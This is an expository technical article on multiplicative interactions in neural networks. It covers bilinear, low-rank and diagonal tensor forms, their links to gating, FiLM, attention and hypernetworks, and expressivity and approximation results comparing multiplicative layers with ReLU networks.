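# Multiplicative interactions as the common form of gating, FiLM, attention and hypernetworks

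## Combining two signals by multiplying instead of adding

A multiplicative interaction is an operation in a neural network that multiplies two computed signals together. A standard layer combines the entries of its input only by adding them, after scaling each by a learned weight. It multiplies the input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of these weights, adds a constant vector called the bias, and then usually applies an elementwise nonlinearity, which is a fixed scalar function applied to each entry, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. None of these steps multiplies one part of the signal by another.

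Many well-known components multiply signals. Gates in recurrent networks scale a stored memory by numbers computed from the current input. FiLM layers, first used to answer questions about pictures, rescale the picture's features by numbers computed from the question. Attention, which moves information between words in a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors. A hypernetwork outputs the weights of a second network. Different research groups built these components for different purposes, but written as equations they look like variants of one operation.

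The degree of resemblance matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses transformers that replace the usual activation functions with multiplicative gating, and it draws on earlier research that treats such models as interpretable by design. If ordinary networks already use multiplication throughout, it is not obvious what these models gain from using more.

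### One layer, two signals

Suppose a network has to combine an input x with a second signal z, the context. For example, x might be the features of an image and z a question about it, or x might be the state of a game-playing program and z a label for the task. Say x has n entries, z has m, and the output has p.

The usual approach is concatenation: stack the two vectors into one long vector [x; z] and apply a linear layer to it. The weight matrix then splits into the columns that meet x and the columns that meet z, so the layer computes

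f(x, z) = Ax + Bz + b.

When the two signals are added, changing the context from z to z′ shifts the output by B(z′ − z) for every x. If x is an image and z is a question about it, the question can shift the layer's output but cannot change how much each part of the image contributes to that output.

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, set against this a layer of the form

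f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b.

The last three terms are the concatenation layer again. U is an m × p matrix of weights on the context, V is a p × n matrix of weights on the input, and b is the bias. The new part is the first term. W is a third-order weight tensor, an array with three indices, and it holds one weight for every triple of context entry i, input entry j and output entry k. Written out, the k-th entry of the first term is

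Σᵢⱼ zᵢ Wᵢⱼₖ xⱼ,

a weighted sum over all products of one context entry with one input entry. (The raised T is the transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row.) Grouping the terms by x gives another way to read the layer: it applies to x a matrix zᵀW + V and a bias zᵀU + b, both of which depend on the context.

Single numbers show the difference most plainly. Let x and z each be 0 or 1, and compute

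f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

An additive function has the form f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z). For any such function, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) is 0, because g(0), g(1), h(0) and h(1) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. For the product xz, the same expression is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the scalar version of the multiplicative layer, wzx + uz + vx + b, it is w, because the linear terms and the bias cancel.

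Statisticians have long used the word interaction in this sense. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the concept, treats two factors as interacting when their separate effects do not combine additively. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, detects interacting pairs of features with the four-point difference, divided by the step sizes. A non-zero result rules out addition but does not prove that the signals were multiplied. For example, ReLU(x + z − 1) also scores 1 on the test because it equals xz at all four corners, but at x = z = ½ it is 0 while xz is ¼.

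The same cancellation explains why Memisevic (2011), in *Learning to relate images*, thought concatenation was a poor way to detect relations. He wanted a unit that responds when one image is a shifted copy of another, whatever the images show. Suppose each image is a row of four pixels with one pixel lit, and (1, 2) means that pixel 1 is lit in the first image and pixel 2 in the second. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are both shifts of one pixel to the right, while (1, 4) and (3, 2) are not. For any additive unit, the scores of the two true shifts have the same sum as the scores of the two false ones, so no choice of weights can put both true pairs above both false pairs. Memisevic instead multiplies each pixel in the first image by each pixel in the second. A product is 1 only when both pixels are lit, so adding up the products of each pixel in the first image with the pixel one place to its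 right in the second gives 1 for both true pairs and 0 for both false ones.

All this applies to a single layer. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that several ordinary layers with nonlinearities between them can approximate any continuous function of x and z. They argue for the multiplicative layer based on which functions a network can represent exactly, the resources this takes, and which functions it learns easily.

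### Full, low-rank and diagonal tensors

The full tensor W has m × n × p entries, so when input, context and output all have width 512, the bilinear term alone has 512³ = 134,217,728 weights. The concatenation layer of the same width has 524,288, and the entire recurrent language model that Jayakumar and colleagues used as a baseline has 88 million parameters. They kept the full tensor to a manageable size by using a short context. With 32 context entries and input and output still at width 512, it has 8,388,608 weights. Most other designs restrict the tensor itself.

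The low-rank form assumes that W is a sum of R simple pieces, each the product of three vectors:

Wᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ Cᵢᵣ Dⱼᵣ Pₖᵣ.

Substitute this into the bilinear term and move each factor next to the signal it touches. The k-th output becomes Σᵣ Pₖᵣ (Σᵢ Cᵢᵣ zᵢ)(Σⱼ Dⱼᵣ xⱼ), or in matrix notation

f(x, z) = P((Cᵀz) ⊙ (Dᵀx)),

where ⊙ is the Hadamard product, the multiplication of two vectors entry by entry. The three-index array has disappeared from the computation. The layer projects each signal to R numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and projects the result to the output, which takes R(m + n + p) weights: 786,432 at width 512 and R = 512.

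*Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* (Kim, On et al., 2016) derives the same formula by factoring each output's weight matrix into two thin matrices. Separate factors for every output would still form two three-index arrays, so all outputs share one pair of projections, and a matrix P mixes the products. Kim et al. also note that giving each projection its own bias, as in (Cᵀz + c) ⊙ (Dᵀx + d), restores terms linear in x and in z. These terms reuse C and D, so they are more constrained than those in the general layer, which have their own matrices U and V.

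Low rank is a serious restriction here. At width 512, each of the R pieces contributes 1,536 parameters, so it would take at least 87,382 pieces to match the parameter count of the full tensor. A rank of 512 gives only about 0.6% as many parameters as the full tensor.

The diagonal form comes from the other reading of the layer, in which the context produces a matrix that acts on x. If that matrix is diagonal, with entries a₁ to aₙ, multiplying by it reduces to a ⊙ x. If a linear map generates the scales, a = Sz, the bilinear term needs only the m × n matrix S, which has 262,144 weights at width 512. In the tensor, Wᵢⱼₖ is zero unless j = k. Input and output must therefore have the same width, and each output entry depends on only one input entry, so any mixing between features has to happen in the layers before and after. The diagonal form is also a special case of the low-rank form, in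 which R = n and identity matrices replace the projections D and P, leaving (Sz) ⊙ x.

| Form | Computation | Weights | At width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation (no product) | Ax + Bz | p(m + n) | 524,288 |
| Full | zᵀWx | mnp | 134,217,728 |
| Low-rank, R pieces | P((Cᵀz) ⊙ (Dᵀx)) | R(m + n + p) | 786,432 (R = 512) |
| Diagonal | (Sz) ⊙ x | mn | 262,144 |

The last three rows count the bilinear term only. Adding U, V and b to the full form brings its count to 134,742,528, which is 513 × 513 × 512. The count factors this way because appending a constant 1 to both x and z lets a single tensor of that size absorb the linear terms and the bias. *Gated Networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the models that grew out of this idea, uses the same device to drop biases from its notation.

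### Bilinear, quadratic, or bilinear after an embedding

Sigaud and colleagues explain that a function of two signals is bilinear if fixing either one makes the output linear in the other. The term zᵀWx is bilinear, so doubling either x or z doubles it, and doubling both multiplies it by four.

If the context is the input itself, z = x, the test no longer applies, because changing one copy of x also changes the other. Each output is then a quadratic form xᵀWₖx, where Wₖ is the slice of the tensor for output k, and doubling the input multiplies the output by four. Some weights also become redundant, because the entries of Wₖ at (i, j) and (j, i) multiply the same product xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. At width 512, the 134,217,728 weights describe at most 67,239,936 distinct coefficients.

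Products can in turn be computed from squares, since xz = ((x + z)² − (x − z)²)/4. Memisevic emphasizes this point. Energy models, which come from vision research, sum the squared responses of linear filters. They don't explicitly multiply two images, but squaring the sum of two responses, one to each image, produces a product as a cross term. A quadratic layer on the concatenation [x; z] therefore includes the bilinear term, along with terms that are quadratic in each signal alone.

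In a third case, very common in practice, the layer applies a nonlinear function e to the context before the product, computing e(z)ᵀWx. The result is linear in x for fixed z, but not in z. Jayakumar and colleagues did this in their language model. To avoid a layer quadratic in the network's state, they passed the state's 2,048 entries through a linear map and a ReLU to get a 32-entry context, then multiplied. The tensor in such a layer describes exactly how x interacts with e(z), but how x interacts with z also depends on e, which the tensor doesn't describe.

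Kim and colleagues measured how much a nonlinearity helped in one such system, a network that answers questions about images. With a purely bilinear fusion of question and image, the network got 63.58% of answers right on a standard benchmark. Applying tanh (a function that squashes numbers into the range −1 to 1) raised this to 64.53%, whether it was applied to both projections before the product or to the result afterward. This is a gain of about one point on a single architecture. The two positions are not mathematically equivalent, because with tanh before the product the layer is still bilinear in the two transformed signals, while with tanh after it the product inside the tanh is bilinear but the layer's output is not.

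### From mapping units to gated networks

Memisevic traces the idea in vision research to the "mapping units" of 1981, in which each of three variables modulates the connection between the other two. Over the next few years the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, wanted units of this kind as switches, because multiplying a signal by 0 removes it and multiplying it by 1 leaves it unchanged. They called a unit that sums weighted products of its inputs a sigma-pi unit, after the Greek letters for sum and product. If each product has two inputs, the unit computes one output of the bilinear term above.

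*Product Units* (Durbin and Rumelhart, 1989) describes a unit that raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results. Training therefore determines which product the unit forms, and the unit can learn any single polynomial term. A layer of ordinary summing units then combines these terms. The sigma-pi unit instead uses fixed products and learned coefficients. Only the sigma-pi unit fits the tensor equation, because a product unit with an exponent of 2 or ½ is not linear in its input.

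Sejnowski's *Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* (1986) uses the three-index weights explicitly. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that switch on and off at random, with probabilities set by an energy function over the states of all the units. In the standard machine, the energy adds up weighted pairs of units. Sejnowski added up weighted triples, wᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ, so the total input to unit i became the bilinear term Σⱼₖ wᵢⱼₖsⱼsₖ. He wrote that a pairwise machine with enough hidden units could in principle learn to map a shape from the retina's frame of reference to the object's own, but that the number of units and the training time would be prohibitive, and that third-order connections learned such mappings much faster.

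He also acknowledged that n units need on the order of nᵏ connections to cover all interactions of order k. One of his examples was finding the axis of mirror symmetry in patterns on an N × N grid. A pairwise machine with 12 hidden units learned the task in about 50,000 trials. Third-order connections from input to output would number on the order of N⁴, and only about N² of them would carry relevant information.

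In 2007, Memisevic and Geoffrey Hinton built a gated network that used the full tensor to learn how one image transforms into the next. According to Sigaud and colleagues, it needed a lot of memory and computation. In *Learning Multiplicative Interactions*, Hinton (2013) told his students that the main trouble with three-way interactions is that "there are far too many of them". His remedy was the low-rank form. Each piece has 3N weights at width N, so N/3 pieces have about as many weights as an ordinary weight matrix. At width 512, that is about 171 pieces. He also warned that training can blow up because the gradient for a weight in this form contains a product of two sums, either of which can be large.

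Meanwhile, the diagonal form spread with little reference to this theory. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, uses gates to keep its memory stable over long sequences, and designers of later architectures adopted gating because it worked.

### The 2020 taxonomy

Jayakumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed multiplicative interaction as a unifying framework for gating, attention, hypernetworks and several other designs. They proved that adding multiplicative layers to a ReLU network strictly enlarges the set of functions it can represent exactly, and they tested the layers in reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their taxonomy describes each design by the restriction on the tensor, by what the context generates, and by the operation that joins the generated object to x. These three descriptions are meant to be equivalent.

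| Tensor | The context generates | Operation on x | Designs they place here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | a matrix | matrix multiplication | hypernetworks |
| Diagonal | a vector | Hadamard product | gates, attention masks |
| Scalar multiple of the identity | one number | scaling | FiLM |

The paper's text describes the taxonomy more cautiously than its table does. It states that the match with hypernetworks is exact when both the generating network and the generated one are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. It says the diagonal form "resembles" gating, which often adds a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range 0 to 1. It discusses attention in one paragraph, then leaves it for future work. It lists FiLM under a single scale per channel in one place and under diagonal forms in the review of earlier work. Both descriptions fit, because each channel of an image gets one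 number for all its positions, while the whole set of channels gets a vector. A design's place in the table can therefore depend on what one takes x to be.

The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead groups designs by whether the product is used to capture high-order interactions, fuse different kinds of data, modulate a signal, or save computation. It puts LSTM gates in the same category as dropout, a training method that multiplies features by a random mask of zeros and ones, even though the mask carries no second signal. The tensor taxonomy distinguishes designs more sharply, and researchers are still extending it. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) recasts the gated layers of transformers as a rank-1 case of a bilinear kind of attention, and describes the result as an interpretive framework that makes no testable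 predictions.

As that last admission suggests, any scheme of this sort can become too easy to satisfy. If the context can pass through an arbitrary nonlinear embedding, every layer that is linear in x for each fixed z belongs to the family. If both signals can be embedded arbitrarily, sums of their products can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so membership carries no information. The claim is therefore informative only if each design is tested against the equation as written. This means fixing z to check for linearity in x, fixing x to check for linearity in z, and noting which added function causes any failure. For example, a layer that multiplies x by a sigmoid gate computed from z alone is linear in x but, because of the sigmoid, not in z.

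## What multiplication adds to the functions a network can represent

Ordinary networks can already approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so multiplication can only help by representing functions exactly, using fewer resources or making learning easier. Jayakumar and colleagues prove a theorem about exact representation and report an experiment that measures the other two benefits together. The theorem concerns the hypothesis space, the set of functions that a type of network can represent exactly for some setting of its weights. Both the theorem and the experiment use the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of standard layers, as the baseline.

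### Theorem 1 and its proof

H_mlp is the set of functions that ReLU networks of any size can represent exactly, and H_mu is the corresponding set for networks with a multiplicative layer in place of each linear layer. By Theorem 1, H_mu contains all of H_mlp and at least one other function.

Multiplicative networks can reproduce any ReLU network, because splitting each layer's input into two parts, x and z, and setting the tensor W to zero reduces a multiplicative layer to the concatenation layer.

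The published example of a function that multiplication adds is x². A multiplicative layer computes it if it receives the same number as input and as context, with a weight of 1 on their product and 0 on everything else. A ReLU after the layer changes nothing, because x² is never negative. It is harder to show that no ReLU network computes x². The published proof relies on kinks, the points where a function's slope jumps. A hidden unit relu(wx + b) has a kink at x = −b/w, and x² has no kinks. According to the proof, a network's output has a kink wherever one of its hidden units does, so it cannot equal x².

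This inference fails because kinks can cancel. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) have a kink at 0, but relu(x) − relu(−x) = x, which has none. A later layer can also remove a kink if its ReLU outputs zero everywhere near that point.

The theorem is still true, but it needs a different proof. In a finite ReLU network with a single number x as input, every unit computes a function of x made of finitely many straight pieces. This is because a weighted sum of such functions is another one, and a ReLU adds at most one break to each piece, at the point where the piece crosses zero. The function x² has no straight piece, because for any x and any h > 0 the average of (x − h)² and (x + h)² exceeds x² by h², whereas on a straight piece the excess would be 0. So no finite ReLU network equals x² on any interval, however short. This proof relies on the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks, which Jayakumar and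 colleagues already use in the next proof in their appendix.

The result also holds for two separate signals. A network that computed xz for all x and z would compute x² when z = x, which no ReLU network can do. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025) cites a 2018 result that ReLU networks can exactly represent every continuous piecewise linear function and no others. H_mlp therefore excludes all curved functions, including products, which are the simplest curved functions of two signals.

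### What the enlargement is worth

Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the hypothesis space is easy. Their Theorem 2 does so by replacing some activations with the Weierstrass function, Σₙ 0.5ⁿ cos(7ⁿπx), which is continuous but has no slope at any point, and which nobody needs in a network. Their argument for multiplication therefore depends on which functions it adds. They regard products as building blocks for similarity measures and conditional statements, and expect many useful solutions to need them.

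The enlargement also depends on the activation. *Why ReLU?* (2026) uses an identity that recovers xy exactly from finitely many additive units when the activation is a polynomial. If the activation squares its input, three units are enough:

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

With this activation, additive and multiplicative networks both compute only polynomials, and additive networks can already compute all of them, so the two hypothesis spaces are identical. Theorem 1 therefore depends on the use of ReLU as well as on multiplication.

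Conditional statements are a weaker example than they seem, because a condition is often either true or false. Suppose z is 0 or 1 and x lies between 0 and M. Then

relu(x − M(1 − z))

equals x when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0, which is exactly xz. If x can also be negative, with size at most M, subtracting relu(−x − M(1 − z)) handles that case. Two ordinary ReLU units thus implement a perfect on-off switch for a bounded signal. This is consistent with the theorem, since z takes only two values and the formula differs from xz in between. Exact multiplication matters when the gate can be partly open, or when the signal has no known bound.

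Theorem 1 also pools networks of every width and depth, so it does not show that a multiplicative network can represent more functions than an MLP with the same number of parameters.

### The cost of an approximate square

A ReLU network can only approximate x², and it needs more units for a more accurate approximation. The simplest method joins points on the curve with straight lines. On an interval from a to a + h, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x), which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. With N equal pieces on [0, 1], h = 1/N and the largest error is 1/(4N²). Reducing that error to one millionth therefore takes 500 pieces, and a network with one hidden layer needs one unit per piece.

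Lowering every line by half the largest gap reduces the error to 1/(8N²), and no choice of N straight pieces does better. An error of one in a million therefore requires 354 pieces. Each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one break between pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 353 units to reach that error.

Depth makes the square much cheaper. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts from a tooth-shaped function g that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units compute it:

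g(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − ½) + 2relu(x − 1).

Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so applying it s times gives a sawtooth gₛ with 2ˢ⁻¹ teeth. Yarotsky then subtracts shrinking sawteeth from a straight line:

fₘ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ.

At x = ¼, for example, the straight line gives ¼ instead of the correct 1/16. Since g₁(¼) = ½, the first correction lowers the value to 1/8. Since g₂(¼) = 1, the second lowers it to exactly 1/16. In general, fₘ joins 2ᵐ + 1 equally spaced points on the curve, and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). Nine steps give 512 pieces and a largest error of 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million.

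Each step takes one hidden layer. The construction in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses at most five units per layer, so nine hidden layers contain at most 45 units. Reducing the error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes another ten layers, whereas a network with a single hidden layer would have to be a thousand times wider.

| Computing x² on [0, 1] | Error 10⁻⁶ | Error 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, equal pieces | 500 units | 500,000 units |
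| Yarotsky's sawteeth | 9 hidden layers, at most 45 units | 19 hidden layers, at most 95 units |
| Fewest units in any ReLU network | at least 9 | at least 19 |
| Multiplicative layer | 1 product, exact | 1 product, exact |

The lower bounds in the third row come from counting pieces. Each ReLU unit can split every existing piece at most once, so U units produce at most 2ᵁ pieces. At least 354 pieces require U ≥ 9, and the 353,554 pieces needed for an error of 10⁻¹² require U ≥ 19. ReLU networks therefore cannot avoid the logarithmic growth in Yarotsky's construction. A product unit avoids this growth, but it saves only tens of units for each product.

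Networks of fixed depth need more units. Yarotsky proves that a ReLU network with k hidden layers needs at least a constant times ε^(−1/(2k)) units to approximate any smooth nonlinear function to within ε. For k = 1, this is the square-root law behind the 500 and 500,000 units in the table. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) generalizes the sawtooth construction so that both width and depth can be increased to reduce the error, with a width of order N and a depth of order L giving an error of order N⁻ᴸ.

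A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products. Yarotsky uses the three-square identity above, so an approximate product takes three squaring subnetworks side by side. Its size still grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, apart from a fixed term that depends on M, the largest input the network must handle. The approximate product is exactly zero when either input is zero, so a fully closed gate lets nothing through. *Classification of Data Generated by Gaussian Mixture Models Using Deep ReLU Networks* (2023) uses only two subnetworks, because it starts from the difference-of-squares identity in the first section.

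### Four smooth units with very large weights

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, prove that with a smooth activation, four hidden units in one layer can approximate a product as closely as one likes. Their formula is

m(u, v) = [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / (4σ₂),

where σ is the activation and σ₂ its second derivative at 0, which must not be zero. (A bias can shift the activation to a point where it is not.) Near 0, a smooth function is a constant plus a linear term, a quadratic term and smaller terms. In the formula, the constants cancel, and so do the linear terms, because each input appears with both signs. The quadratic terms leave (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, up to the factor σ₂. The relative error is of order u² + v², so the formula is accurate only for small inputs.

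To handle larger inputs, the network multiplies them by a small number λ before the activation and divides the result by λ² afterward. In the paper's text λ goes to infinity, which must be a slip, since the argument works only if λ goes to 0, as in the caption of the corresponding figure.

Softplus, σ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), illustrates how large the weights become. It is a smooth version of ReLU whose second derivative at 0 is ¼, so the output weights are ±1/λ². For u and v between −1 and 1, the largest error is about λ²/6. With λ = 0.1, the output weights are ±100 and the largest error is about 0.0017. Reducing that error to one millionth requires output weights of about ±170,000.

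At that point, rounding becomes a problem because all four units output numbers close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the product is calculated from the tiny differences between them. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds such numbers by up to 0.00000003, and the output weights multiply this error to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times the intended error. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, and consider 1/λ of about 10 enough for a reasonable approximation. Four units therefore work well for an accuracy of a few parts in a thousand, but not for one part in a million.

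Other constructions keep the weights small by using more units. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) combines N smooth units with different scalings so that all the unwanted terms below order N cancel. The resulting network multiplies d numbers in about log₂ d layers of at most 2Nd units each, with all weights below a constant. *Neural Approximation by Function Composition* (2026) uses more layers instead. Its module has 2n − 1 layers of at most four units each, also with bounded weights, and its output never overshoots the true product. The size of the weights in the product gate of *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), however, depends on the accuracy required, as in the four-unit formula.

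The gap widens when a network has to multiply many numbers together. Lin and colleagues show that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n variables, which is 1,048,576 units for n = 20. Multiplying in pairs takes 19 products over five levels, which requires somewhat more than 76 smooth units. Multiplicative layers also need five levels, since N layers of degree two reach degree 2ᴺ, but they use one unit per product and compute it exactly.

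The need for exponentially many units also depends on the inputs being continuous. If all n inputs are 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when their sum is n, so a single unit, relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), computes it exactly. Lin and colleagues use a steep sigmoid in the same way.

### An experiment on sums, gates and dot products

Jayakumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on three functions of two vectors: their sum, one vector gated by the other, and their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The MLP had one hidden ReLU layer, and the multiplicative network had one multiplicative layer followed by a linear layer. For each input size, they looked for the smallest network that reached a mean squared error of 0.1. They trained each network for 6,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using batches of 100 examples with Gaussian inputs, and kept the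 best result from three learning rates.

The MLP needed fewer parameters than the multiplicative network for sums. For gating and dot products, the multiplicative network's parameter count grew quadratically with the input size, while the MLP's seemed to grow exponentially. Removing weights below 0.001 made the multiplicative network much smaller for sums and dot products because most entries of its tensor were close to zero, whereas the MLP used all its parameters.

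If the exponential growth were a property of the functions, it would be a strong reason to use multiplication. But a short calculation, which is not in the paper, rules this out for the dot product. For two vectors of length d,

x · z = ¼ Σᵢ [(xᵢ + zᵢ)² − (xᵢ − zᵢ)²],

which is a sum of 2d squares, each of a single number that a hidden unit can form by adding or subtracting two inputs. Suppose all these numbers lie between −T and T, and approximate each square by N straight pieces. Each approximation is too high by at most T²/N². The squares come in pairs with opposite signs and a factor of ¼, so each pair contributes an error of at most T²/(4N²), and the whole dot product is off by at most dT²/(4N²). To keep the error below δ, it is enough to take N = (T/2)√(d/δ), rounded up. The network then has about Td^(3/2)/√δ hidden units in one layer. Each unit has 2d + 2 parameters, so the total grows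 roughly as d^(5/2), which is polynomial.

For d = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.1, T = 8 and N = 72 are sufficient. The network has 14,400 hidden units and about 2.9 million parameters, most of them zero. The Gaussian inputs in the experiment are unbounded, but xᵢ + zᵢ falls outside [−8, 8] only about once in 65 million draws, so the resulting error is negligible. For larger d, T only needs to grow like the square root of log d. The multiplicative network represents the same function exactly with about 10,200 parameters, a large but limited reduction by a factor of about 285.

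A similar argument applies to gating, where each output depends on one entry of x and the matching entry of z. If K hidden units can approximate the gate for one pair, Kd units can approximate it for all d pairs, and the number of parameters grows quadratically in d.

The steep curves for the MLP must therefore come from training. Adam did not find the small networks that exist, at least within 6,000 steps. The fixed error threshold also makes the task harder as d grows. The dot product of two standard Gaussian vectors has variance d, so reaching an error of 0.1 means explaining 90% of the variance when d = 1 and 99.9% when d = 100.

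*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem by Matus Telgarsky that gives an exponential lower bound on network size. A ReLU network with on the order of L² layers and L² units can compute a certain sawtooth function, but every network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units has an average error of at least 1/32 on it, whatever its weights. The book notes that the theorem is about approximation, not optimization. The result of the experiment by Jayakumar and colleagues, by contrast, could reflect a failure of optimization, which would not establish a limit on approximation.

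Training struggles with products because the best linear fit to a product can be zero. Suppose x and z are independent and both average zero. The average of xz·g(x) is then the average of z times the average of x·g(x), which is zero for any function g. The product is thus uncorrelated with every function of x alone and, by symmetry, with every function of z alone, so a network that starts by fitting a linear function has nothing to learn at that stage. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the same point in terms of gradients, whose first-order signal vanishes for a product. It also summarizes earlier theory in which networks learn linear structure first and higher-degree terms later, faster when these terms build on directions the network has already learned. In models linearized around their starting weights, learning terms of degree ℓ takes on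 the order of d^ℓ features or examples. For products this is d², which is large but again not exponential.

Ordinary networks do sometimes learn to compute products. The same work cites a two-layer network that Zipser and Andersen trained in 1988 to convert the position of an image on the retina into a position relative to the head. Its hidden units learned to multiply retinal position by eye position, as neurons in a part of the monkey's parietal cortex do, although the architecture did not require it.

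### How much a single product unit can represent

A quadratic neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, (a · x)(b · x), which expands into a weighted sum of the products of every pair of input entries. *Infinite-Dimensional Feature Interaction* (2024) argues that such a unit moves the network from an n-dimensional space of features into a space of n(n + 1)/2 interactions. For n = 512, that is 131,328 distinct products, including squares.

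However, a single unit has only 1,024 weights in that case, so it cannot set the coefficients of these products independently. It cannot even represent x₁² + x₂², because in two dimensions a product of two weighted sums is zero along at least one line through the origin, while x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin. Two units can represent it, one for each square. The dimension of the interaction space therefore describes what many units can represent together, and the number of units limits which quadratic functions a layer can represent. This is the same restriction as the low rank of the tensor.

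According to Chrysos and colleagues, the advantage of the Hadamard product is that it captures nonlinear interactions with an amount of computation that grows only linearly with the length of the vectors. This is true of the multiplication itself, but the projections before it take as much computation as any other matrix multiplication.

### High frequencies and inputs outside the training range

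Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) ask whether multiplication weakens this bias. They study networks that multiply N piecewise-linear factors, each a ReLU of a linear map of the input. Their analysis assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that its weights barely change during training. Training then behaves like regression with a fixed kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs. The kernel has an eigenvalue for each frequency, and the network learns frequencies with larger eigenvalues faster.

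For inputs on a sphere of dimension d, Wu and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue for a high frequency k is at least of order (N²k)^(−d/2). They compare this with the rate of order k^(−d) that earlier work gives for ordinary deep networks. When d = 2, quadrupling k divides the first expression by 4 and the second by 16. They conclude that multiplication speeds up the learning of high frequencies.

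The proof does not fully establish this. Wu and colleagues state both rates as lower bounds, and a higher lower bound for one network does not show that its eigenvalues are larger. The bound also shrinks as N grows, yet in their experiment on functions on a sphere, networks with 6 or 9 multiplications fitted the target faster than networks with 3. The guarantee of convergence to the kernel also requires a width of at least 2^(4N−2). Wu and colleagues call this reasonable because N is at most 15 in practice, but for N = 15 it is more than 10¹⁷ units. The theory therefore makes faster learning plausible for networks with few multiplications, but the evidence for networks with more is experimental. The paper also cites Choraria and colleagues (2022), who reached the same conclusion for second-degree products, again in the kernel regime.

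Exact representation matters more for inputs outside the training range. A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear along any direction. However well it fits x² on the training range, its error grows without limit farther out. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime, trained ordinary networks extrapolate linearly, while multiplicative networks of degree N extrapolate as polynomials of degree at most N. When they trained both kinds on a cubic function, the ordinary network continued in a straight line outside the training range, while the multiplicative one came close to the true curve.

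Even if a network can represent the right function, training may not find it. Wu and colleagues state that a degree-two network should recover any quadratic form exactly if the training set includes the unit vectors along each axis and their negatives, but this condition is not sufficient as stated. In the plane, x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ agree at all four of these points because the interaction term x₁x₂ is zero there, so a network trained only on those points cannot recover both functions. Their experiment used x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction term. The network extrapolated successfully when the training data covered all directions, but failed when both coordinates were always positive.

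On a more realistic task, the gains from multiplication depended on the scoring. Wu and colleagues trained networks to take pictures of two handwritten digits and output a number determined by both. They used 90 of the 100 possible digit pairs for training and the other 10 for testing. When outputs were rounded to the nearest integer, multiplication raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 43.6% to 55.4% for a fully connected network and from 61.7% to 82.5% for a convolutional one. On the pairs seen in training, it lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 98.0% to 92.6%. When an answer counted as correct if rounding either up or down gave the right number, multiplication no longer helped the fully connected network on unseen pairs (80.2% against 80.5%).

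### Separation results from 2026

Gated layers with a ReLU gate multiply a ReLU unit by a linear one, which makes them piecewise quadratic. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) argues that their error therefore falls faster with size than that of MLPs, much as keeping the quadratic term in a Taylor expansion gives a better local fit. For a smooth function of one variable, standard interpolation theory gives an error of order 1/N² for N linear pieces and 1/N³ for N quadratic ones, so using ten times as many pieces reduces the error by a factor of 100 if they are linear and 1,000 if they are quadratic. The paper constructs weights that achieve the best scaling in one dimension and checks the predicted slopes in experiments. This difference in rate applies to smooth functions in general, whereas the logarithmic gap in the table concerns one function that a product unit computes exactly.

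*Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (Tang and Townsend, 2026) proves a stronger separation, but it concerns division. The paper studies rational activations, which are ratios of two polynomials with learned coefficients. A network with rational activations can approximate a network with a standard smooth activation to within ε, using a size that grows as a power of log log(1/ε). But for some rational functions, a smooth network must grow at least as fast as log(1/ε) to reach the same accuracy.

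The functions used to prove this lower bound become sharper as the required error shrinks. One is ε/(x² + ε), a spike whose second derivative at the top is −2/ε. A smooth network with bounded weights needs more and more units to match this curvature as ε shrinks. The proof depends on the bound on the weights, because a smooth network with unlimited weights can become more accurate without adding units. The four-unit product is an example.

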